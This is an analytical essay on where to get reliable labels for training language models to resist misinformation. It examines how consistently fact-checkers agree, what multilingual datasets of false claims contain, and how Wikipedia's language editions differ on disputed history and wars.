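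Withdrawing a wrong label is harder than adding a new one through a booster shot, because the model has already been trained on the mistaken pair. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capital cities showed that retraining on the truth can leave errors behind. Developers would at least need to record the source and date of each label so that they could find the affected pairs.

### Protection in other languages

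Raza and colleagues took their claims from a few fact-checking sources. They did not measure whether immunizing a model in one language protects it in another, and they call for studies across more languages. There is reason to doubt that the protection would carry over fully. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text, after removing from that text every mention of the subjects the model would be asked about. In the strictest version of the test, the study found very limited signs that facts learned in English were available in Persian. This was a deliberately hard case, because English and Persian share no script and almost no vocabulary.

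Results for fact-checking itself are a little more hopeful. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Every model was most accurate in English, and the smallest Llama model did no better than guessing in Arabic. But a fixed adjustment to the models' internal activity closed an average of 75% of the gap between English and the other languages without retraining. The models apparently contained much of the relevant information but didn't use it outside English, so correcting a falsehood in English might sometimes help in Arabic if developers made a similar adjustment.

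Translation would not solve the whole problem, because an English list leaves out hoaxes that never circulated in English. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) cites research showing that only about a third of repeated misinformation claims appear in more than one language. Models may need the most help with claims that appear in only one language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers asked two models to write false articles. The models complied less often in English than in many other languages, and less often when the article was about the United States than when it was about many other regions.

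### Multilingual collections of false claims

*PolyTruth* is one collection that could supply pairs of false claims and corrections in many languages. Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) built it to train classifiers, programs that sort statements into true and false, but its pairs are in the format that immunization needs. The false half contains 30,243 claims that European fact-checking organisations debunked between 2009 and 2024, taken from the MindBugs Discovery dataset. The claims are spread very unevenly across more than 25 languages. Russian has about 4,488, Hungarian and Romanian have around 1,000 each, and Estonian, Latvian and Azerbaijani have fewer than 500 each.

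For each false claim, Gouliev and his co-authors generated a true statement with an OpenAI model, or took one from the news where no direct correction was available. Fact-checkers therefore decided which claims were false, but a language model wrote most of the statements labelled true. The best classifier sorted 87.1% of the statements correctly, but it might have done so partly by recognising machine-written text.

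Many corrections also depend on the word of an interested party. In the samples that Gouliev and colleagues print, the Romanian correction to a rumour about a 5% tax on online banking cites the finance ministry's denial. Another correction, about a plan to replace the euro, cites the Latvian finance ministry, and Tallinn's water company and the health board vouch for the city's tap water. These bodies are well placed to know the answer, but they have reasons to prefer a particular one. Even an honest denial of a planned tax can become outdated if the government changes its mind, and a model trained on it would keep repeating the denial.

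Other collections include explanations of their labels. EuroVerdict, used in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), has only 1,642 entries in eight European languages, but people wrote its explanations of why each claim is true or false, working with professional fact-checkers. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) covers French and German and uses language models to write justifications that link the evidence to each verdict. Explanations like these would let a developer see the basis for a label before training a model on it.

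In *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues labelled whole articles using the web pages of EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service that debunks pro-Kremlin stories. The "disinformation" articles are those the project set out to debunk, and the "trustworthy" ones are sources it cited in its replies. The project's judgment thus determined both labels. If the project overlooked good evidence for a story it debunked, the trustworthy articles would lack that evidence too.

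A developer could combine many sources. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) brings together 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. But such collections depend on fact-checkers, and Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts active projects in 70 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, after a year in which more projects closed than opened. Some collections cover more languages by translating claims from elsewhere, but the translated claims don't capture the rumours and disputes of the people who speak those languages.

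### Whose consensus

Raza and colleagues would limit the training to claims that are false by broad consensus and leave the rest to human oversight, which would avoid the hardest cases. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle who should provide the claims or how to keep the collection free of bias, and they call for input from fact-checkers, social scientists and policymakers. They describe developers choosing falsehoods "based on societal values and factual consensus". A developer can use values to decide to address a claim about bleach before one about the hollow Earth, because bleach hurts people, but not to show that either claim is false.

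A consensus is the consensus of some group. For the age of the Earth, the relevant group is geologists. They know the evidence and agree, so the disagreement of millions of creationists does not undo the consensus. It is much less clear which group should count for Crimea. In 2014, 100 states voted for the United Nations resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 voted against it and 58 abstained. The states that took a side favoured the resolution by about nine to one, but its supporters made up only just over half of the UN's members. A developer who consulted Russian state media instead would find near-unanimous support for the opposite view.

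For ordinary hoaxes, the working consensus would usually come from fact-checkers. Their agreement means less if they have all quoted the same ministry. Many claims in small languages will have only one verdict, since few organisations work in those languages and most misinformation stays within one language. A developer who looks for disagreement between fact-checkers will find none for these claims, and may add a disputed one to the training data without any overseer seeing it.

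## Fact-checkers' verdicts as labels

Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who investigate public claims and publish a verdict on each, usually with the evidence for it. Their archives are the most convenient source of false claims for model immunization, and a developer who uses an archive relies on the fact-checkers' decisions about which claims to check, how to word them and how to rate them. Someone else may later have converted those ratings to "true" or "false".

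### From a claim to a label

Fact-checking organisations cannot check every claim made by politicians and social media users, so each must choose which ones to check. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, compare several organisations' published selection policies. PolitiFact, an American site, picks statements that are verifiable, significant and possibly misleading, and tries to balance its coverage of Democrats and Republicans. Snopes, which specialises in rumours, follows its readers' interests, which it gauges from searches, submissions and trending topics. Full Fact, in Britain, keeps to subjects of national interest for which reference sources exist and its staff have expertise.

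FactCheck.org, another American organisation, asks the speaker for evidence when a statement looks suspect, and runs a full check only if the evidence is inadequate. Its website does not list the statements that the staff found well supported, so a developer looking at the archive can't tell them from statements that nobody examined.

Fact-checkers normally sum up a claim in one sentence before rating it, and a small change in that sentence can change the rating. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) includes an example. Snopes rated False the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, while PolitiFact rated a nearly identical claim Mostly False. Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because lawmakers' office budgets had increased.

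The scales differ too. PolitiFact has six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, which it gives to claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. The Washington Post's Fact Checker awards one to four Pinocchios. Snopes adds labels such as Miscaptioned and Satire, which describe the type of item and don't fit on a scale of truth. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warns that editors' standards may drift over time.

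To train a model on fact-checkers' ratings, such as Pinocchios, researchers first convert them into a few common labels. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and reduces their verdicts to six ratings. The researchers converted 68 common verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a language model to rate the other 45,800 or so. The model was right 84.9% of the time in a test on easier verdicts. If it did equally well on the rest, nearly 7,000 ratings would have been wrong before the researchers reviewed its 1,564 least confident predictions.

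The middle of the scale causes the most trouble. A developer can leave out claims rated Half True or count them as false, which teaches the model to reject claims that are partly right. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about the news, experts marked claims "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted them. They marked everything else "true", including claims open to legitimate disagreement. This is a fair way to grade a chatbot, since it doesn't penalise an answer on an unsettled question. But the same labels would be harmful as training data, because they would present contested claims as established facts.

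### Agreement beyond chance

If two organisations judge the same claims separately and reach the same verdicts, the verdicts probably don't depend much on who happened to write them. The simplest measure is the share of claims on which they agree. It can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are "false", as in this invented example with 100 claims:

| | Second checker says false | Second checker says true |
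|---|---|---|
| First checker says false | 80 | 10 |
| First checker says true | 5 | 5 |

The checkers agree on 85 claims. However, the first calls 90 claims false and the second calls 85 false, so they would often agree even if each handed out verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would say "false" 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85) and both would say "true" 1.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.15), so chance agreement is 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the checkers get from chance towards perfect agreement:

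kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose instead that the checkers had agreed that 45 claims were false and 40 were true, with the same 15 disagreements. They would still agree on 85 claims, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.70.

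Real archives look more like the first example. Lee and colleagues report that only 10.95% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 28.65% of Snopes's rated the claim True or Mostly True. With so few claims rated true, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so it's best to check raw agreement too. High agreement on either measure doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since two checkers can make the same mistake.

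### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the ambiguous range, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False. Altuncu and colleagues report that 77 of the fact-checks in her study overlapped and that the verdicts matched on 49 (64%). Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which reports a kappa of 0.52 and describes it as much lower than social scientists accept when they code data.

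Lee and her co-authors reached a more favourable conclusion with a larger sample. They collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and used a program to find claims that both had checked. Of 749 matching claims, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
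| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Miscaptioned, Scam |
| The two focused on different things | 59 | The congressional pay raise |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot (True); only one did (False) |
| One checked earlier than the other | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack (Unproven, then False) |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

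Carson, a Republican politician, wrote in 2014 that "anyone" who took part in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and face deportation. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated it Mostly True because it took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because it thought the word could mean any American.

One contradiction in 749 pairs should reassure readers of fact-checks, who can see the explanation beside each rating. A developer who keeps only the ratings would see many more mismatches. Even after Lee and her co-authors merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True, 193 of the 749 pairs (25.8%) did not match. Some of these pairs involved different claims and so were not real disagreements, but a program that combined the two archives automatically could not identify them.

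Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, looked separately at whether fact-checkers call a statement false and how severely they judge the falsehood. For 109 statements that Donald Trump made as president, the correlation between the Washington Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's ratings was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact rated it half true because he had received an award for donating land.

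Markowitz and his co-authors found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false at all. But the Post's database contains only statements that it considered false or misleading, so they could look only for statements that PolitiFact rated as true and the Post did not. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, one appeared in the Post's database.

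Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers counted as agreement. The communication scholar Michelle Amazeen found consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, but she counted all degrees of inaccuracy, from mild to harsh criticism, as the same verdict. Studies that keep the full scale find less agreement. In Brazil, Altuncu and his co-authors found matching verdicts in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks from the 2022 election, a rate of 68%, which is close to the American figures.

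Whether fact-checkers agree also depends on the subject. Lee and her co-authors describe a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues, in which three American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only one of them, PolitiFact, had checked claims about the influence of racism. Whether the climate is changing is a factual question with strong evidence, while judging the consequences of debt depends on economic theory and on which consequences one cares about.

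### Experts and crowds

Fact-checkers can usually skip a claim that is too unclear to rate, which probably raises their agreement. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to verify about 300 claims taken from chatbots' answers, without letting them skip the unclear ones. Agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. It was 0.72 when experts judged whether an answer was politically neutral. This is surprising, since people normally think facts are easier to agree on than neutrality.

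The experts also recorded their reasoning, so Wilde and his co-authors could see that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can know which governments have complained and still disagree about whether that counts as most states speaking openly.

More senior experts settled the disagreements, so the final labels look more certain than the judgments behind them. The experts also missed some errors. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI system had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI system was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

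For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles. All three agreed on only 49.3% of the articles, according to *Studies show professional fact checking is subjective* (2024), published by The Patriot Post, a conservative opinion site. Laypeople in the study read only headlines and openings. The 2021 paper's main result is that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of these laypeople matched the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals' ratings matched each other.

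Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X), lets users attach notes to posts they consider misleading. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) compares these notes with replies that link to a professional fact-check from Snopes, PolitiFact or TruthOrFiction. Only 581 tweets, 0.9% of the total, had both a note and a link. The verdicts matched for 80.2% of these, which Pilarski and colleagues describe as a high level of agreement.

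A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of this agreement could be due to chance. If the verdicts matched on 80.2% of 581 tweets, they differed on about 115. The paper reports 117 tweets that at least one side called "not misleading", so both sides gave that verdict on only about two, and kappa is close to zero. Both groups mostly review tweets they consider misleading, so their verdicts usually match, but they rarely call the same tweet "not misleading".

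Some of the mismatches may come from poor links between tweets and fact-checks. In a sample, human raters judged about a fifth of the linked fact-checks less than "somewhat related" to the tweet. The 80.2% is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and it doesn't show that a crowd can replace professional verdicts as a source of labels for true claims.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

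Two fact-checking organisations can agree on every statement they both check and still produce very different archives. Markowitz and his co-authors randomly sampled 100 of PolitiFact's fact-checks of Trump and found that FactCheck.org had checked 21 of the same statements and Snopes only eight. The organisations did not disagree about whether any of these statements were true. Allein and Moens describe a collection of transcripts from the 2016 presidential and vice-presidential debates in which nine news and fact-checking organisations had marked sentences worth checking. Only one of 880 sentences was marked by all nine.

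Most research on fact-checking coverage starts from fact-checks, so it can't find the claims that fact-checkers missed. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, started from 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that had spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They searched Google and found fact-checks for 63 of them (47%). They counted only articles from outlets that a ratings site considered unbiased and highly credible, so the real share may be somewhat higher.

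Fact-checkers had covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of 32 about people being unable to vote. They had also covered 52% of the right-leaning rumours and 21% of the left-leaning ones. Wack and colleagues found that this partisan gap shrank once they took the type of claim into account, so it may reflect political bias less than it appears to. A supposed anomaly in a vote count, where the numbers are public, may be easier to refute than a story about what happened at one polling station.

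A model trained on these fact-checks would learn from many corrections about vote counts but few about access to voting. Even if every label were correct, the model might be better protected against one political side's rumours than the other's. The right label for the 72 rumours without a fact-check is "unknown". A developer who treats everything outside the archive as true would be endorsing rumours that no fact-checker has examined.

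Because fact-checking organisations select different claims, their combined archives cover more claims, but most claims have only one organisation's verdict. In FACTors, more than one organisation had checked just 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims (less than 3%), although the automatic matching will have missed some. A developer can infer little about the other 97% from high agreement on this overlap, especially if the claims that several organisations check tend to be the most blatant hoaxes.

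### The dispute over the method

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticized fact-checking as a whole in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers have no systematic way of choosing statements, split one statement into several or merge several into one before rating them, and treat predictions and claims about causes as simple facts. In their view, fact-checkers who work this way assume that facts are unambiguous, and therefore that a politician who disagrees with a fact-checker must be wrong or lying.

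In a 2016 debate, for example, Hillary Clinton said that independent experts had studied Trump's tax plan and concluded that it would eliminate 3.5 million jobs. A fact-checker can find out whether the experts said so, but nobody could know in 2016 whether the jobs would disappear, and economists might have disagreed about the cause if they had. A single label on the whole sentence covers all of these questions, and a model trained on it might learn to treat a forecast as a fact.

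Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had condemned a whole profession based on selected examples. She argued that consistent verdicts on campaign advertisements are evidence that fact-checkers' methods are reliable, and she defended the benefits of fact-checking for democracy. Uscinski answered that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree either because they all have access to the truth or because they share political biases.

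Uscinski is right that agreement counts for less when the parties are not independent, and fact-checkers do read each other's work. PolitiFact, for example, cited Snopes's earlier check when it called the story about DMX's vaccination false. But shared bias is a poor explanation for why fact-checkers agree that a quotation is fabricated, since even a hostile reader can look up the original speech. Markowitz and his co-authors also provide a little independent evidence. They checked ten of Trump's statements without consulting published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight and reached a majority on the other two, and their results supported the published verdicts.

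The criticism is strongest for the kinds of statement it singles out, and a developer could act on it while still using fact-checkers' verdicts. The developer could leave predictions, causal claims and sentences that combine several assertions out of the training data, or have a person break them up. The remaining dataset would be smaller, with a larger share of fake photographs and invented quotations and a smaller share of political claims.

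### Across languages and countries

Nearly all of these studies compare American organisations that work in English, consult the same government statistics and often share professional training. *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and uses a language model to match claims with the same meaning, whatever their language. About 11.7% of claims had more than one fact-check. Only about a third of these were checked in more than one language, so verdicts can be compared across languages for about one claim in 25.

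Those claims are not typical. The word most closely associated with claims in several languages was "Pfizer", the name of a COVID-19 vaccine maker, while claims that mentioned laws or the government were more likely to stay in one language. A rumour about a vaccine concerns everyone who might receive it, and the medical evidence is much the same everywhere. A dispute about a country's laws or history is more likely to divide communities, and fact-checkers outside the country are less likely to have given a verdict on it.

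Quelle and colleagues report that more than 90% of the fact-checks in each group of matching claims had the same rating. They calculated this figure to test their matching method, and it does not show that fact-checkers agree across cultures. They left out the 30% of fact-checks whose ratings they could not convert, and did not separate pairs in one language from pairs in two. Most of the remaining ratings were "false" or "mostly false". If 90% of all ratings are "false", two fact-checks of unrelated claims will have the same rating 82% of the time.

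*Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, by Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), covers three organisations in the United States and three in India. The study used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify whether each article improved or damaged the image of the politicians it mentioned. On a scale from −1 (every article was damaging) to +1 (every article was flattering), all six organisations had negative averages, ranging from −0.10 for PolitiFact to −0.28 for Snopes and India's Alt News. That alone doesn't show bias, because an article that exposes a politician's false statement will usually make the politician look bad.

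Within India, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi scored −0.07 in Boom, −0.28 in Alt News and −0.66 in OpIndia. A developer who took Indian labels only from OpIndia would get many more corrections that reflect badly on one party, even if every verdict were accurate. However, Singh and colleagues did not compare verdicts, and they measured topic overlap only between organisations in the same country.

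No published study seems to have tested directly whether fact-checkers in different countries give the same verdicts on the same claims. Existing figures, such as those on American fact-checkers' agreement about Trump, don't show whether fact-checkers in Belgrade and Pristina would agree about Kosovo. They might agree on more than outsiders expect, such as how many states recognise it, and disagree mainly about which statements count as factual claims.

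A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give fact-checkers in several countries the same claims to judge independently, including claims about each country's own disputes. They would need to fix the wording in every language, include enough true claims for kappa to be meaningful, and allow the answers "unproven" and "not a factual claim". A second round in which everyone saw the same evidence would also help. If most of the disagreements disappeared, the cause would have been access to information, which developers could address. Any that remained would more likely come from different standards or interpretations of the wording.

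Such a test could include only languages that have fact-checkers. Quelle et al. counted 181 organisations verified by the International Fact-Checking Network, of which 86 worked in English, followed by 11 in Spanish and 10 in French. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2024) counted as many as 457 active projects in 111 countries, and its 2026 census found about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Three-quarters of the more than 100 organisations in a recent survey said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, according to the Reporters' Lab. Meta, which pays fact-checkers in many countries to review posts on Facebook and Instagram, ended its American programme in early 2025.

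Small fact-checking organisations that survive could still have their verdicts given less weight. A developer with conflicting verdicts might want to favour the more credible fact-checker, and Altuncu and his co-authors show how one could calculate a credibility score. In their example, the score rises with years of activity and the number of fact-checks, among other things. They present it only as a demonstration, but a score like this would place a new organisation in a small language community below a large American one, even on questions about the new organisation's own country.

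Some languages have no system for monitoring news. *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026) describes an Irish-language site belonging to Pravda, a pro-Russian network that copies its content into dozens of languages. Fact-checkers found the site through informal contacts, because no such system existed for Irish. Machine translation had made it almost free for the network to add a language in which hardly anyone was checking the news.

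Virtually all Irish speakers are bilingual and can read fact-checks in English, but other communities don't have this fallback. Erdocia and Walsh mention speakers of Santali, an Indian language, who went without reliable health information during the COVID-19 pandemic. To protect a model in Santali, a developer could translate English verdicts about vaccines, and these would probably be accurate and useful. But for a rumour that circulates only in Santali, the developer would have to find another reference source or leave the claim unlabelled.

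## Wikipedia as the reference text

Where no fact-checker has examined a claim, Wikipedia is the obvious alternative. It has editions in more than 300 languages, while 70 languages have active fact-checking projects, and anyone can copy it for free. It also covers settled matters that fact-checkers rarely rate, such as the height of a mountain. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, note that YouTube links English videos arguing for a flat Earth to the English Wikipedia article on the idea. FEVER, a fact-checking test, bases all its verdicts on Wikipedia. Developers also train models heavily on it. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, calls its language editions core training data for multilingual models, so a defence that consults Wikipedia may be checking a model against the model's own training text.

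Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, stores facts in a form that programs can read and gives each thing one identifier for all languages. Mount Everest is Q513 in both Chinese and Italian, so a program can find matching articles without translating their titles. The matching can still go wrong, as when Chen's simple search for identifiers returned Singapore for "Sin" and the computer company Sun Microsystems for "Sun".

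### One rule, many encyclopedias

Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia separately, though they sometimes translate articles between editions. All editions share a few principles, including a neutral point of view, but each community writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own administrators, who can block other editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself.

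Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to present the significant views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion, but not to decide which view is right. Two groups of editors can therefore follow the rule carefully and still write very different articles because they rely on different sources. A defence that treats a sentence from Wikipedia as a verdict on what is true relies on a judgement that the editors never agreed to make.

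### The Battle of Posada

In November 1330 the army of Wallachia, now part of southern Romania, trapped a Hungarian army under King Charles I in a mountain pass and defeated it. Romanians remember the battle as a defence of their independence. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) collected the citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles about the battle as they stood in February 2026. Of the 119 citations, only 2 appeared in more than one edition.

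Creanga and his co-authors then used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview model to sort the citations into four groups: pro-Romanian, pro-Hungarian, neutral and contested. Many citations were little more than a surname and page number, so a program searched the article for the author or title and gave the model about 300 characters on either side of the match. The prompt summed up the pro-Romanian story as "heroic defense" and the pro-Hungarian one as "treacherous trap".

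| Edition | Citations | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian | Neutral or contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 41 (91.1%) | 1 (2.2%) | 3 |
| Hungarian | 52 | 12 (23.1%) | 13 (25.0%) | 27 |
| English | 22 | 7 (31.8%) | 0 | 15 |

The paper gives the percentages, and the counts here are the only whole numbers that fit them and add up to 119. These counts contradict the paper's remark that the Hungarian article has fewer references.

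The model judged how Wikipedia's editors used a source, which may differ from what the cited historian argued. A historian who doubts much of the Romanian tradition could still count as pro-Romanian if editors cite him only for the scale of the Hungarian defeat. The Wallachians did win, so a passage can favour Romania and be accurate. The 91.1% figure measures emphasis, and the study did not check how many citations supported a false statement.

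Human annotators mostly agreed with the model. One checked half of the Romanian and English citations, and another checked all the Hungarian ones. Neither saw the model's answers. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 for Romanian, 0.75 for English and 0.85 for Hungarian. But only one person checked each language, and Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers may share the national views the study was trying to measure.

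The lack of shared citations is also hard to interpret. Romanian editors naturally cite historians who write in Romanian, which few Hungarian editors can read. Creanga and his co-authors did not compare these articles with ones on an uncontested topic, so articles about a bridge or a species of beetle might share just as few references. Earlier research they cite found millions of sources in other editions that the English one lacks, which suggests that low overlap is common. Separate reference lists don't amount to independent evidence either. Much of what historians know about the fighting comes from one fourteenth-century Hungarian chronicle, so many of the 119 citations may lead back to that account.

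### Change over time

To study changes over time, Creanga and his co-authors used articles on two other disputes. They had a model score 29 versions of these articles, saved at intervals between 2005 and 2024, on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for accounts more favourable to Romania.

One dispute concerns Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940 and that now lies mostly in Moldova. The Romanian article's score fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article's score moved between 30 and 65, then jumped to 72 in 2024. For two decades the Russian article almost entirely omitted Soviet deportations from the region, and it mentioned them only slightly in 2024. The other dispute concerns a night raid in 1462 by Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, on the Ottoman sultan's camp. The Romanian article's score peaked at 85 in 2020 and dropped to 72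 by 2024, while the Turkish article's drifted from 70 to 65 and the English article's stayed at 70.

Taken literally, the 2024 scores mean that the Russian account of Bessarabia had become more favourable to Romania than the Romanian account. Creanga and his co-authors speculate that Russian editors grew more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because the researchers converted the model's confidence in its classification into a measure of intensity. A mildly pro-Romanian article could therefore outscore a fervent one if the model classified it with higher confidence. They also compared a Romanian article about the region with a Russian article about its accession to the Soviet Union. The human annotators checked the citations about Posada, but not these scores.

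It is safer to conclude that the articles changed, so developers who take a label from Wikipedia need to record which version of the article they used.

### Which subjects divide the editions

Chen compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 languages. An encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, made it possible to measure the distance between any two articles. Encoders handle some pairs of languages better than others. Even for neutral subjects such as chemical elements and colours, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore subtracted that average:

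calibrated distance = distance between the two articles − average distance between neutral articles in the same two languages

Suppose the Persian and Indonesian articles on a concept are 0.20 apart, and the Hindi and Chinese articles are 0.40 apart. The calibrated distances are 0.093 and 0.011, so the Persian and Indonesian articles are the ones that differ unusually, even though their raw distance is half as large.

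Religion had the highest average calibrated distance (+0.034) and science and technology the lowest (−0.024). Politics averaged close to the neutral baseline (+0.005) because its concepts varied so much. Descriptions of "censorship" and "refugee" were among those that differed most between editions, while descriptions of "democracy" were among the most similar, along with those of "evolution", "bacteria" and "DNA". Similar definitions of democracy do not imply agreement about whether a particular country is democratic.

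With two other encoders, religion also ranked first and science last, but religion was not reliably above the baseline. Chen did not compare the distances with human judgments, and a large distance can mean either that editors disagree or that they wrote about different aspects of the same thing. The ranking still gives some support to using Wikipedia for settled science, such as the Earth's age, where a developer would find similar accounts in most languages, but less for religious questions such as the meaning of martyrdom.

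Even plain numbers differ between editions. In *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined nine geography articles in up to five languages. For K2, the world's second-highest mountain, they report a death rate of 29.5% in the Chinese edition, 26.5% in the Italian and 26.4% in the German. They calculated the German figure from 80 deaths and 302 ascents, but that gives 26.49%, which rounds to 26.5%. The German and Italian editions therefore agree, and only the Chinese figure differs.

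The English edition gave Everest's height as 8,849 metres, while another gave 8,848. Cappa and colleagues treat the lower figure as out of date and note that the mountain is rising by about 2 millimetres a year, but at that rate it would take 500 years to gain a metre. The difference more likely arose because China and Nepal announced a new measurement of 8,848.86 metres in 2020. It would be a mistake to train a model to treat "8,848 metres" as misinformation. The study is a small pilot and gives no overall rate of contradictions, but its examples suggest that a program comparing numbers would find many differences unrelated to culture or politics.

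### Articles about wars

National loyalties should matter most in articles about wars. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) studied articles from 20 Wikipedia editions on 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English, identified who did what to whom in each sentence, and scored the verbs for power and agency (the capacity to act on purpose). In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack has more of both than Alice.

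The English, Hebrew, Japanese and Russian editions portrayed their own side as having more power, more agency or both than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed theirs as having less. Much of this difference may reflect who won the battles. Japan's side won 61% of its battles in the sample and the Arabic-speaking side won 31%. Across the 20 languages, the correlation between winning and being portrayed as more powerful was 0.95. Some differences between languages remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara took the result of each battle into account.

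Oeberst and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared how different language editions covered 35 conflicts between groups, such as the Falklands War in English and Spanish. Each edition tended to present its own group as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict. This is consistent with the later result, because a side shown as weak can also look innocent. An article that describes its own side as overpowered may be just as partisan as one that celebrates a victory.

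The bias Oeberst and colleagues found was stronger for recent conflicts. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* cites previous research showing that the more of an article's editors come from one country, the more responsibility the article assigns to the other party.

Editions whose communities had not fought in a war described it in similar ways, with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Xia and Gomez-Zara suggest that editors consult these uninvolved editions when revising an article about their own country's war. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is incomplete because Xia and Gomez-Zara did not calculate the same score for the editions of countries that had fought, so how much more those differ is unknown. The uninvolved editions may also resemble each other because their editors translated the same English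 article.

### How accounts grow closer

Separate editions can also correct each other. Napoleon's army fought the Austrians near Vienna in 1809 at the Battle of Aspern-Essling. According to *Converging “Truths”?* (2025), the French article called the battle a French victory until 2007, while the German article called it an Austrian one. The French article has since been changed to describe an Austrian victory with no strategic effect. The two editions' figures for French casualties differed by 9,000 in 2007, but by 2024 they differed by only 500, at 26,500 and 27,000.

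The study covers more than 100 old battles. It reports that accounts generally moved closer together over two decades, especially after Wikipedia's editors added links between languages and standard boxes of facts, which made contradictions easier to notice. Part of the apparent change in wording may come from the method, which measures how far each article is from an average of articles as they stood in 2020. A version from 2006 would look distant from that average even if nobody had disagreed, though this problem doesn't affect the casualty figures.

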